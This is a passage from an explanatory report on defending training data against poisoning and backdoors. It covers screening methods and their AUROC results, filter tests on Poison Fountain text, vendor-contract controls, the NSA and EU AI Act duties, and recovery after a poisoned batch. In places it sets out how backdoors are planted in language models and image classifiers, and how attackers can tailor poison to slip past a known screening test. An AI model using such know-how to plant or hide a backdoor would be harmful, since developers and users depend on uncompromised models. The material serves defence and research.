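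This is a serious objection to automatic bans, especially for preference judgements. Tahmasebian and colleagues distinguish problems with one true answer for everyone from recommendations, where ratings are personal opinions. They tested aggregation methods only on the first kind. Good results on those problems do not justify using the same scores to mark a labeller's opinion of a joke as wrong.

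If auditors ignore all disagreement, a labeller who always prefers answers that recommend one company's drug could claim to have unusual taste. An auditor can separate questions of fact, such as whether an answer gives the correct dose, from questions of judgement, such as whether its tone is appropriate, and apply accuracy scores only to the questions of fact. For questions of judgement, the auditor can ask an independent group to label the disputed items and see whether some members make the same choice. If one in five of them also finds a joke insulting, the labellers who first called it insulting probably gave their real opinion.

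An independent group helps much less if someone has altered the data itself. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in *SAGE* in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples in which the attacker had altered the content but left the label unchanged. The original labellers of such examples would have done nothing wrong, so checking their work would not reveal the attack either.

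Developers should also keep every labeller's original answer, not only the winning one. The hallucination project plans to release its sentence-level labels so that other researchers can combine them differently. If a developer later learns that two accounts belonged to the same attacker, it can use the original answers to remove both accounts' votes and recalculate the labels. It could not do this with only the final labels, which also don't show which decisions were close.

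## Screening a dataset for poisoned examples

A developer who cannot tell which labeller or vendor is dishonest can still look for poisoned examples in the data. Screening methods score every example and delete the suspicious ones, usually before training. Some of these methods work well against label attacks on small image datasets. The filters developers run on text were built to remove bad writing, and in 2026 tests, they let through a lot of fluent false text.

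### What the methods measure

| Method | Takes in | Computes | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and quality classifiers | The text of each document | Length, symbols and repetition, or a quality score | Documents outside the limits |
| Duplicate removal | All the documents | How much text they share | All but one copy |
| Nearest-neighbour test | Features and labels | How many similar examples have a different label | Examples that most neighbours contradict |
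| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Features from a model trained on the suspect data | How far each example lies in an unusual direction | The most extreme examples in each class |
| Confident Learning | Labels and a classifier's predictions | Whether another label is much more likely | Probable label errors |
| Influence tracing | A trained model and something it did wrong | How much each training example contributed | The largest contributors |

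Features are the numbers that a neural network computes from an image or text on the way to its answer. Similar inputs usually get similar features. A nearest-neighbour test finds the *k* examples whose features are closest to those of the example in question, and calculates

score = (neighbours with a different label) / *k*

If a labeller marks a truck as a deer and 17 of its 20 nearest neighbours have the label "truck", the score is at least 0.85.

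Spectral signatures rely on the trigger's effect on a model. Images with the trigger have something in common that the rest of their class lacks, so a model that has learned the backdoor tends to shift their features in the same direction. The method finds the direction *v* in which the features of a class vary most, and scores each example by

((*f* − μ) · *v*)²

where *f* is the example's features and μ is the class average. SPECTRE estimates the average and the spread in a way that a few extreme examples cannot easily distort. It then rescales the features so that ordinary variation is equal in all directions, which makes the poison stand out more. Activation clustering, a related method, splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned.

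Confident Learning looks for label errors of any kind. It starts with a classifier's predictions for examples it did not train on. Suppose images labelled "truck" get an average probability of 0.8 for "truck". If an image labelled "deer" gets 0.9 for "truck", the method counts it as a probable truck because 0.9 is above that average.

Influence tracing needs a known failure to start from, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for routine screening. A simple version estimates the contribution of training example *x* to a bad output *z* as

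(learning rate) × (gradient for *x*) · (gradient for *z*)

added up over saved checkpoints. A gradient lists how the model's error changes with each parameter. The product is large when training on *x* pushed the model towards producing *z*. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so tracing through a large corpus requires approximations. If 250 documents all taught the model the same response, deleting the largest contributor alone would change very little, and the developer would have to find most of the group.

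### The same test on different features

Researchers often summarise a screening method's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned example higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In October 2026, Dey and Islam used this measure to find out whether the choice of features matters more than the choice of test. They screened the CIFAR-10 labels from their FLIP attacks, in which 1,500 of the 50,000 labels were wrong. For the attack that made a model classify dogs with the trigger as cats, they ran the same neighbour test with features from three sources.

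| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The same type of classifier, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since a developer who had the correct labels would not need to screen them. It shows that the classifier's features work well for screening unless the classifier has trained on wrong labels. A classifier that trains on dogs labelled "cat" learns to give those dogs cat-like features, so their neighbours are then also labelled "cat".

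Dey and Islam's most successful test compares each image with the average features of every class:

score = (similarity to the best-matching class) − (similarity to the labelled class)

Wrong labels distort these averages, so the test drops the 20% of images farthest from each average and recalculates it. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring images, about 6% of the dataset, and trained a new classifier on the rest. For comparison, they did the same with SPECTRE, which Jha and colleagues had recommended as a defense against FLIP. Each result is the average of three training runs.

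| Attack | Screening | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

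SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class because it cannot identify which class contains the poison. To catch 90% of the wrong labels in the truck attack, it had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, while the class-average test deleted 69. When the researchers gave SPECTRE the attacker's target class, which no real defender would know, it became roughly competitive on the dog attack. It then found 83% of the wrong labels and deleted 1,739 correctly labelled images, while the class-average test found 90% and deleted 2,082.

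Features from an outside model help only methods that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering instead searches within each class for the pattern that the trigger creates in a poisoned model, a pattern DINOv2 never learned. Its AUROC among images labelled "cat" fell from 0.903 to 0.122 when Dey and Islam switched it to DINOv2 features.

Using DINOv2 is also faster. Computing the features, screening the data and training the final classifier took 1.08 times as long as training alone. SPECTRE took twice as long as training alone, because the developer must first train a model on the poisoned data.

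### Why a better detection score can mislead

Each test below deleted the same number of images. On the dog attack, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average test, but it left the new model far more compromised.

| Test | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
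| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but a developer deletes only the highest-scoring images. Suppose 5% of the 48,500 correctly labelled images score higher than every poisoned one, and the rest score lower. The AUROC is then high, at 0.95, but the top 2,425 images are all correctly labelled. A developer who deleted the top 2,728 would remove only 303 of the 1,500 wrong labels.

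AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, gives more weight to ranking poisoned examples near the top, so it is a better guide here. It is still imperfect, because a variant of the neighbour test scored higher on both measures but left slightly more of the attack in place on both pairs of classes.

Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging a defence by training a model on the data it keeps. Researchers can do this because they know the trigger, but a developer facing a real attack does not know which trigger to test. The developer could plant backdoors in a copy of the dataset, screen the copy and measure how well those backdoors still work in a model trained on the remaining data.

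Another option is to search the finished model for unknown triggers. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that activates a backdoor. They call it arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, but it requires a lot of computing power, and they consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

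### Attackers who know the test

Dey and Islam also simulated an attacker who has the developer's screening code and changes only labels that the code will treat as ordinary. When this attacker targeted the class-average test, that test found only 1.4% of the wrong labels in the dog attack, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5%. The neighbour test is also harder to evade, since with the same limit on how suspicious a label could look, the attacker could place 579 wrong labels without triggering the class-average test but only five without triggering the neighbour test.

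In a related experiment, the developer deleted 5% of the data. The neighbour test caught 45.0% of the wrong labels and the class-average test caught 28.4%, yet the retrained models had similar attack success rates of 22.2% and 24.2% respectively. Each model was trained three times, so that difference could be chance. Dey and Islam conclude that catching more poisoned examples eventually stops helping.

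This experiment only weakly supports a general rule. Both tests left more than half of the wrong labels in place, so it does not show what happens when a test finds nearly all of them. The attacker's efforts to stay hidden had also reduced the attack's success rate from 94.7% to less than 30%, even without screening. A stronger attacker might lose less effectiveness, since this one chose which images to relabel but did not redesign the attack around the screening. Dey and Islam do not claim that their method is robust to an attacker who knows it.

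The study covers one dataset of small images (CIFAR-10), one type of classifier and four pairs of classes. Screening removed the attack on the truck-deer pair almost completely but left a success rate of about 24% on the other three pairs. The researchers plausibly attribute the difference to how many images of one class could take the other label without conflicting with the labels of most of their neighbours. They found 265 dogs that could pass as cats but no trucks that could pass as deer. The count is zero for 29 of the 90 possible pairs, but they tested only one of these 29.

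DINOv2 may also have had an advantage on these pictures. A nearest-neighbour classifier using its features labels CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy, because DINOv2 trained on similar photographs from the web. Its features might separate medical scans or satellite images much less well.

### Starting from a few verified examples

Looking for wrong labels is less useful against clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct. Han and colleagues designed SAGE, also published in October 2026, for a developer who has already confirmed a few poisoned examples. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, an expert has verified two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in total.

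Twenty-two images are too few to train a classifier. SAGE instead trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give images of the same class similar features. It then compares every image in the suspect dataset with the 22 verified ones and estimates the probability of poison as

*ĝ* = Σ *wⱼgⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*, with *wⱼ* = exp(τ × similarity to image *j*)

Here *gⱼ* is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes the image if *ĝ* is at least 0.5. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. SAGE deletes it with τ = 13, which gives *ĝ* = 0.83, but keeps it with τ = 3.5, which gives *ĝ* = 0.22. The paper gives both values for what appears to be the same configuration, so anyone reproducing the method would need to check which one it used.

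The first three attacks in the next table are meant to change the classification of one chosen image, and the others plant backdoors. The ranges cover three strengths of alteration.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success rate without a defence | Success rate with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 15–35% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient Matching | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
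| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |

SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images against the first three attacks and deleted between 769 and 995 images in total. EPIC, a defence that drops isolated examples during training, did about as well against Gradient Matching but deleted more than 19,000 images. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting, so a success rate of 5% means the attack worked once.

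SAGE was less thorough on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. This still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%, probably because the attack needed more poisoned images than were left. The result is more hopeful than that of Dey and Islam's adaptive attack, where catching more wrong labels made little difference.

SAGE depends heavily on which examples the expert has verified. When the researchers picked the clean images at random instead of balancing them across classes, it deleted about 1,500–2,200 clean images, up from 180–220 in the same experiment. It also needed about five verified poisons to find a comparable number of the others. The researchers did not test what happens if the expert mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one, which is a serious gap because earlier work they cite found that other defences collapsed when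 less than 1% of their supposedly clean reference set was poisoned.

Finding the first poisoned examples may be the hardest part. In these tests about 1% of the images were poisoned, so an expert who could recognise every poisoned image would have to inspect about 200 random images to find two. If there were 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, the expert would have to inspect about 800,000 to find two. SAGE is therefore best suited to cleaning up after an incident has revealed some of the poisoned examples.

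The verified poisons also have to resemble the ones still hidden. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would probably weaken the attack, or use two different methods and let the defender find the poisons made with one of them. Han and colleagues discuss greater variety as a threat but do not test it.

### Fluent falsehood in text

Filters for language-model data look for signs of bad writing, such as repeated lines, too many symbols or unfinished sentences. Learned quality classifiers compare documents with examples of good text. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in an article about a drug leaves its length, grammar and style intact. A filter can't detect this error without information about the correct dose.

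Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested reconstructions of four public filtering pipelines on real output from Poison Fountain, the campaign to feed bad data to AI crawlers. They collected 2,000 responses from the service and had three people check a sample of 322. About two thirds of the sample contained at least one false claim, misused programming function or error in logic.

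The StarCoder2 project's code-filtering pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. The filters removed almost none of the excess errors. Among the code documents checked by hand, 66.5% were faulty before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

The text pipelines gave very different results.

| Share of documents kept | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
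| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web crawl | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

DCLM's filtering removed nearly all the poisoned text, but it is not a good defence because it also removed nearly all the genuine documentation. Most of the poisoned text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, which technical writing full of numbers and symbols often breaks. DCLM's learned classifier, used alone, would have kept 42.6% of the poisoned text but only 11.2% of real English web pages. Poison Fountain's text was also more predictable to a language model than ordinary web text, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would be more likely to keep it.

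Format mattered just as much for pages from a crawler tarpit, a site that traps crawlers by serving endless pages of generated text. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of one set of these pages, but only 16.4% of the same pages without the punctuation at the end of each paragraph. Zhang and colleagues found one page of such text among 443 million documents in the released FineWeb dataset.

Poisoned text is easier to catch when nobody has tried to make it look natural. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested a backdoor planted with such text, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned document as low quality.

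Removing duplicates helps if an attacker reuses the same pages. Common Crawl had captured 179 pages from a homemade tarpit, but only 55 were distinct. All 14 captures from Poison Fountain were distinct, because the service generates a new response to every request. Removing duplicates also made no difference to the comments that Graf and colleagues planted in archived web pages, because they compared whole documents, and two documents with the same comment still differ if their articles do.

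Language models have so far performed poorly when asked to check the text. Six models given the same instructions as Zhang and colleagues' human annotators agreed with them only weakly to moderately, with kappa between 0.16 and 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. Furukawa and Oprea tested four filters on fine-tuning data, including a language-model judge, and most settings of those filters found no poison.

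*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that word-frequency filters and language-model judges caught every example of an ordinary backdoor but at most 6% of the examples in a subtler attack, even when the judge was told how the attack worked. In the main tests the whole dataset was poisoned, which puts methods that look for an unusual minority at a disadvantage. If an attacker supplied only part of the data, those methods would have clean examples to compare with the poisoned ones.

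A developer can check code by confirming that the functions it uses exist and running it to see whether it works. Checking facts is harder because it requires a trusted source for every subject. Zhang and colleagues also suggest blocking sites whose operators openly call them sources of poison, but this doesn't stop people who hide what they are doing.

### False alarms when poison is rare

False alarms are an even bigger problem in screening for poisoned examples than in detecting AI-written answers, because poisoned examples are much rarer. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a test detects 99% of poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones.

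| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250 | 99,999,750 |
| Flagged | about 248 | about 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | about 2 | about 99,000,000 |

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. One person spending a minute on each flagged document would need more than eight working years to review them all, and might still not recognise the poison. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 400,000.

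The developer could delete all the flagged documents without reviewing them. This would remove 1% of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents, far too few to create the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250. Deleting everything is a good choice if the clean documents are easy to replace. It is a much worse choice if the false alarms are mainly medical texts or texts in a language with little training data, since the developer could lose most of its data of that kind.

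Real tests have higher false-alarm rates. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method for datasets that pair images with text, detected an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 test datasets and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean examples. At those rates, screening the 100 million documents would produce about 246 correct flags and 5.4 million false ones.

Running a second test on the flagged documents could clear most of the clean ones. If it were as accurate as the hypothetical first test and made unrelated mistakes, about 245 poisoned and 10,000 clean documents would remain flagged. A third such test would leave about 243 poisoned and 100 clean. But tests that all react to unusual text would probably flag many of the same clean documents, so the second test should measure something different, such as whether the document's claims are true or where it came from.

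## Contracts, legal duties and recovery

A developer who buys data can use the contract to require the vendor to keep records, open them to inspection and report intrusions quickly. Most legal rules on training data require disclosure or quality rather than security, and the EU's duty to resist data poisoning does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. If poisoned data is used in training anyway, the developer can tell which models to retrain only if somebody recorded what each one was trained on.

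### Following 50,000 images

Suppose a developer orders 50,000 labelled photographs of road signs. The vendor gets the photographs from freelancers, hires a subcontractor to label them and delivers ten batches of 5,000.

| Handover | Control | Record it leaves | Attack it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographers to vendor | Vendor hashes each photograph on arrival | Source, date and hash | A photograph altered before it arrived |
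| Vendor to subcontractor | Contract names the subcontractor, and software assigns photographs at random | Which account received which photograph | Somebody using a rented account |
| Labellers to subcontractor | Gold questions and three labels per photograph | Every account's original answers | Colluders who lie about a few photographs |
| Subcontractor to vendor | Subcontractor also sends the developer a hash of the original answers | The hash and its date | Answers changed before the subcontractor hashed them |
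| Vendor to developer | Vendor signs a list of photographs and labels | The signed list | Photographs changed before the vendor signed |
| Quarantine to training store | Independent team relabels a sample, and two people approve the batch | Test results and names | Clean-label poison, or very few false labels |
| Training store to model | Training software checks hashes and logs each batch | Which batches went into which model | Poison that passed every earlier check |

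The hash in the fourth row takes almost no effort to add and addresses a serious weakness. Without it, an employee at the vendor could change 1,500 labels after the subcontractor returned them, and the vendor would then sign the altered file. The FLIP attack needed that many changed labels to plant a reliable backdoor in a dataset of this size. With the hash, the developer can ask for the original answers, confirm that nobody has changed them and repeat the majority vote, so the employee would need an accomplice at the subcontractor to avoid detection.

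This is an example of separation of duties, which means dividing a job so that nobody can complete it alone. The person at the developer's company who approves a batch should not be able to edit the training store, and the vendor should not choose which photographs the developer relabels. The NSA guidance applies the same idea to records by recommending a signed log that people can add to but not delete from, so that no single party can secretly change the data. This works only if different people run the log and the data store.

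### Accepting batches in stages

Under staged acceptance, the developer tests each batch of data before using it or paying for the next. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued with agencies in seven other countries, advises keeping outside data on an isolated system and scanning it for malicious content and poisoning before moving it to internal storage.

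Automated scans miss many false labels, so suppose an independent team also relabels 200 random photographs from each batch. Honest labelers mislabel 1% of photographs, and the developer rejects any batch with six or more wrong labels in the sample.

| Labels falsified across the order | Chance that a given batch fails | Chance that at least one of ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 15% |
| 500 (1%) | 21% | 91% |
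| 1,500 (3%) | 81% | Almost 100% |

An honest vendor has a 15% chance of failing at least once, so one failed batch justifies checking more photographs but not accusing anybody. The running total of wrong labels is more informative. Across all 2,000 relabelled photographs, it should be about 20 if the vendor is honest and about 40 if somebody falsified 500 labels. Detecting 500 falsified labels is worthwhile because FLIP usually succeeded with that many.

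If only 50 labels in the whole order were false, the sample would contain about two of them, and the developer would mistake them for ordinary errors. Relabelling also does nothing against a clean-label attack.

A small check on every batch, even from a vendor with a good record, forces an attacker to spread false labels out or use fewer. Without it, the attacker could wait until the buyer checks later batches less and then put all 1,500 false labels in the last one. That would make 30% of the batch wrong, which even a sample of 20 would reveal.

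### What the contract should say

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the developer should ask for a clause that requires the vendor to include the same terms in its contracts with subcontractors. The developer should also ask for the name of every firm with access to the data and for the right to refuse new ones. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to identify subcontractors and ensure that suppliers, including indirect ones, report incidents "upon discovery". It also suggests that contracts grant audit rights, restrict the use of a client's data for training and set continuity requirements.

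A contract that requires a vendor to report a breach "upon discovery" is too vague, because the vendor might notice a strange login in March and decide only in June that it has discovered a breach. A better clause would require notice within, say, 48 hours of the vendor first suspecting an intrusion. The notice should state when the intruder had access, which systems were involved and whether the intruder could change files as well as read them. Mercor's letter of June 2026 did not cover the last point.

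Audit rights are of little use if the vendor deletes the labellers' original answers after delivery, because an auditor who arrives a year later can only read the vendor's policies. The vendor should keep the answers, account records and access logs for as long as the developer uses models trained on the data. This conflicts with deleting labellers' identity documents quickly. A permanent account number, kept separately from the documents, would preserve most of what an investigator needs.

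A contract may require the vendor to pay for relabelling and retraining, but a small vendor might go bankrupt before it could pay to retrain a large model.

### The NSA guidance of May 2025

The guidance that the NSA issued with its partners covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a working system receives gradually stops resembling its training data. It recommends ten practices:

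1. Use reliable sources and track provenance.
2. Verify integrity during storage and transport.
3. Sign the original data and every revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data and control access to it.
6. Encrypt data.
7. Store data on certified devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques.
9. Delete data securely.
10. Reassess the risks regularly.

Most of these are ordinary computer security measures, and several mainly protect secrecy. A signed and encrypted file of false labels could satisfy nearly all of them. Only the first concerns the accuracy of the data, although the guidance later recommends fact-checking and software for finding unusual examples.

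The guidance recommends that buyers consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify formally that their products are free from "known compromised data". A supplier that has never checked for poisoned data can honestly sign such a certificate. A more useful certificate would list the tests the supplier ran and their results. Elsewhere, the guidance makes a similar recommendation, that curators and model developers should ideally provide evidence that their filtering works.

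The guidance says curators of web-scale datasets should publish a hash for each item, periodically download the data again, and remove or review anything that has changed. They should also certify, to the best of their ability, that the dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. No curator could know this about billions of web pages, and the guidance calls filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor". It advises organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

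Two parts of the guidance could mislead a developer. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, but this gave no visible protection in the 250-document experiment. It also says that sudden changes in a system's performance are more likely to mean an attack, while slow ones suggest drift, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

### The eight-country guidance of March 2026

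The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. It released a revised version in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new sections on quarantining data, testing model performance and assessing supply chain integrity.

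The revised guidance deals more with purchasing than the NSA's does. It tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials and to write an incident response plan for their AI supply chain. It also warns that a comparison in a performance test is invalid if someone has also poisoned the reference data.

NCSC-NZ writes that earlier joint reporting "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it links to the May 2025 guidance, which calls poisoning a viable threat and names no incident.

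Both documents are advice, so an organisation that ignores them breaks no law unless a contract or regulation refers to them.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest rules on data apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. They do not apply to a company that buys 50,000 images for a photo-sorting app.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to manage where data comes from and how people label and clean it. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible" free of errors, and Recital 67 makes clear that these standards also apply to labels. The article covers data quality but does not mention attacks. A dataset containing clean-label poison might well meet its standards, since every label is correct.

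Article 15 requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning. The same paragraph requires systems to withstand attacks by "unauthorised third parties", a term that may not cover a labeller whom the developer pays. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so it probably covers dishonest labellers too.

Article 25 is the provision most relevant to the purchase of 50,000 images. It requires the developer of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, reads this as covering suppliers of inputs generally in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). A labelling company seems to be included because it sells a service. It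 is less clear whether a company that sells a finished dataset is included, because the article does not name data. The article also exempts people who release most kinds of component under a free and open-source licence, so a developer who downloads a free dataset may have nobody to sign an agreement with. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but using them would be voluntary.

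The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed all these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore train a system on unchecked data, start selling it in November 2027, and keep selling it unchanged.

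The same law allows fines for breaking the rule on supplier agreements, but only against "providers and operators". A labelling company may be neither, in which case the developer alone would pay any fine.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* explains. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the template covers public and private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data. It is meant largely to help copyright holders, and a summary that mentions private datasets will not show whether a particular batch from a particular vendor was among them.

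### China, California and who checks

China's national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers labelling tools, instructions, staff and the checking of results. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, includes a form of separation of duties, since the same person may not both label and review data within one task. Much of the Chinese material is about keeping unlawful content out of models, which is a different problem from preventing hidden backdoors.

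California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets since 1 January 2026. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it cleaned them.

| Rule | Applies from | What it demands | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 10 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Quality | An outside body for some systems, the developer itself for others |
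| EU, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Resistance to attack | Same as Article 10 |
| EU, Article 25 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Disclosure from supplier to developer | Authorities, which can fine |
| EU, public summary | August 2025 | Disclosure | The developer writes it, and the AI Office supervises |
| China, GB/T 45674-2025 | November 2025 | Quality and secure labelling | The developer or an assessor it hires |
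| California, AB 2013 | January 2026 | Disclosure | No routine inspection |

An outside assessor would mostly read documents. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system's technical file to include where its datasets came from, how people labelled them and how the developer cleaned them. Those records would be very useful after an attack, but an assessor would not find 500 false labels by reading them.

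### Finding the affected models

Suppose the vendor reports, eight months after delivery, that somebody falsified labels in batch 7. The developer first hashes its stored copy and compares the result with the hash it recorded on arrival. If the hashes match, the labels were falsified before delivery. If they differ, somebody has altered files in the developer's own storage, and every other dataset there is suspect too.

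The developer has 12 models in use and these records:

| Model | What it learned from | Affected by batch 7? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | All ten batches | Yes |
| 3 | Batches 1 to 5 | No |
| 4 | Started from model 2, then trained on other data | Yes, by inheritance |
| 5 | New photographs that model 1 had labelled | Possibly |
| 6 to 12 | Unrelated data and starting models | No |

Four models need attention. Two of them never trained on batch 7, so a search for training runs that read the file would have missed both. Model 5 is a borderline case because experiments by Jha and colleagues suggest that a backdoor hardly spreads through such labels unless the attacker designed them to spread it.

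Without these records, the developer knows that batch 7 was bad but not which of its 12 models were trained on it. Ordinary tests cannot show that any of them is unaffected. The developer can retrain all 12, which may be far too expensive, or leave some in use without knowing whether they are safe. If other companies have downloaded the models and built on them, the developer cannot count the models at risk.

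The two sets of guidance barely cover this stage. If the training database fails its certificate check, the NSA says to abort the training run and audit the database, but it gives no procedure for a model that has already finished training. NCSC-NZ recommends a registry of approved model versions, which would at least let the developer switch back to an earlier one.

In the meantime, the developer should stop any training run that reads batch 7, withdraw or replace the four models, and warn anyone who received copies. It should quarantine the batch instead of deleting it, because investigators will want to see which labels changed and which accounts supplied them. EU law lets the AI Office order companies to keep such data for the systems it supervises directly.

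### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

The safest repair is to return to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any poisoned data, and retrain from there without that data. Whether such a checkpoint exists depends on the order in which the training data was used.

Developers usually shuffle their data. Batch 7 is a tenth of the 50,000 photographs, so the first 100 that the model sees will include about ten from it, and no later checkpoint from that run is clean. The same problem arises when poisoned data is rare. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a pretraining run, the first one appears on average after 0.4% of the run. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 5% would almost certainly have to restart from the beginning.

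Recovery takes much less work if the developer uses the purchased data only late in training. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model on the 50,000 photographs can go back to the original model and repeat only the fine-tuning. This is a good reason to keep data from less trusted sources out of pretraining, even if it would be useful there.

The developer could also limit how many models each batch affects. Both sets of guidance suggest training several models on different data and comparing or combining their answers. If ten models were each trained on a different batch, batch 7 would affect only one of them, and the developer could retrain just that one. But each model would be trained on only 5,000 photographs and would probably be less accurate.

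Before retraining, the developer has to decide what to remove. Deleting all of batch 7 is simple, but relabelling it would be better if it contained most of the photographs of a rare sign. The developer should also check the same accounts' work in the other batches.

### Removing a behaviour without retraining

Retraining a large language model from scratch may cost too much, so developers will want to repair the existing one. NCSC-NZ says that pruning (deleting parts of the network), compression and further fine-tuning can reduce some poisoning attacks but often lower the model's performance.

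Fine-tuning works best against a backdoor when the developer knows what the attacker planted. It weakened the language-switching backdoor because the researchers could teach the opposite behaviour directly. General training on clean data did not remove the backdoor from the agents that Hu and colleagues built.

A successful repair is hard to confirm. If the developer knows the trigger and sees no bad response in 300 independent tests that include it, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of bad responses to the trigger is below 1%. That may still be too high for an agent that encounters the trigger thousands of times. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, 300 clean tests are almost no evidence that the repair worked, because the same tests would not have activated the backdoor before the repair either. Retraining from a clean checkpoint without the poisoned data removes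 this uncertainty about that data, even if nobody finds the trigger.
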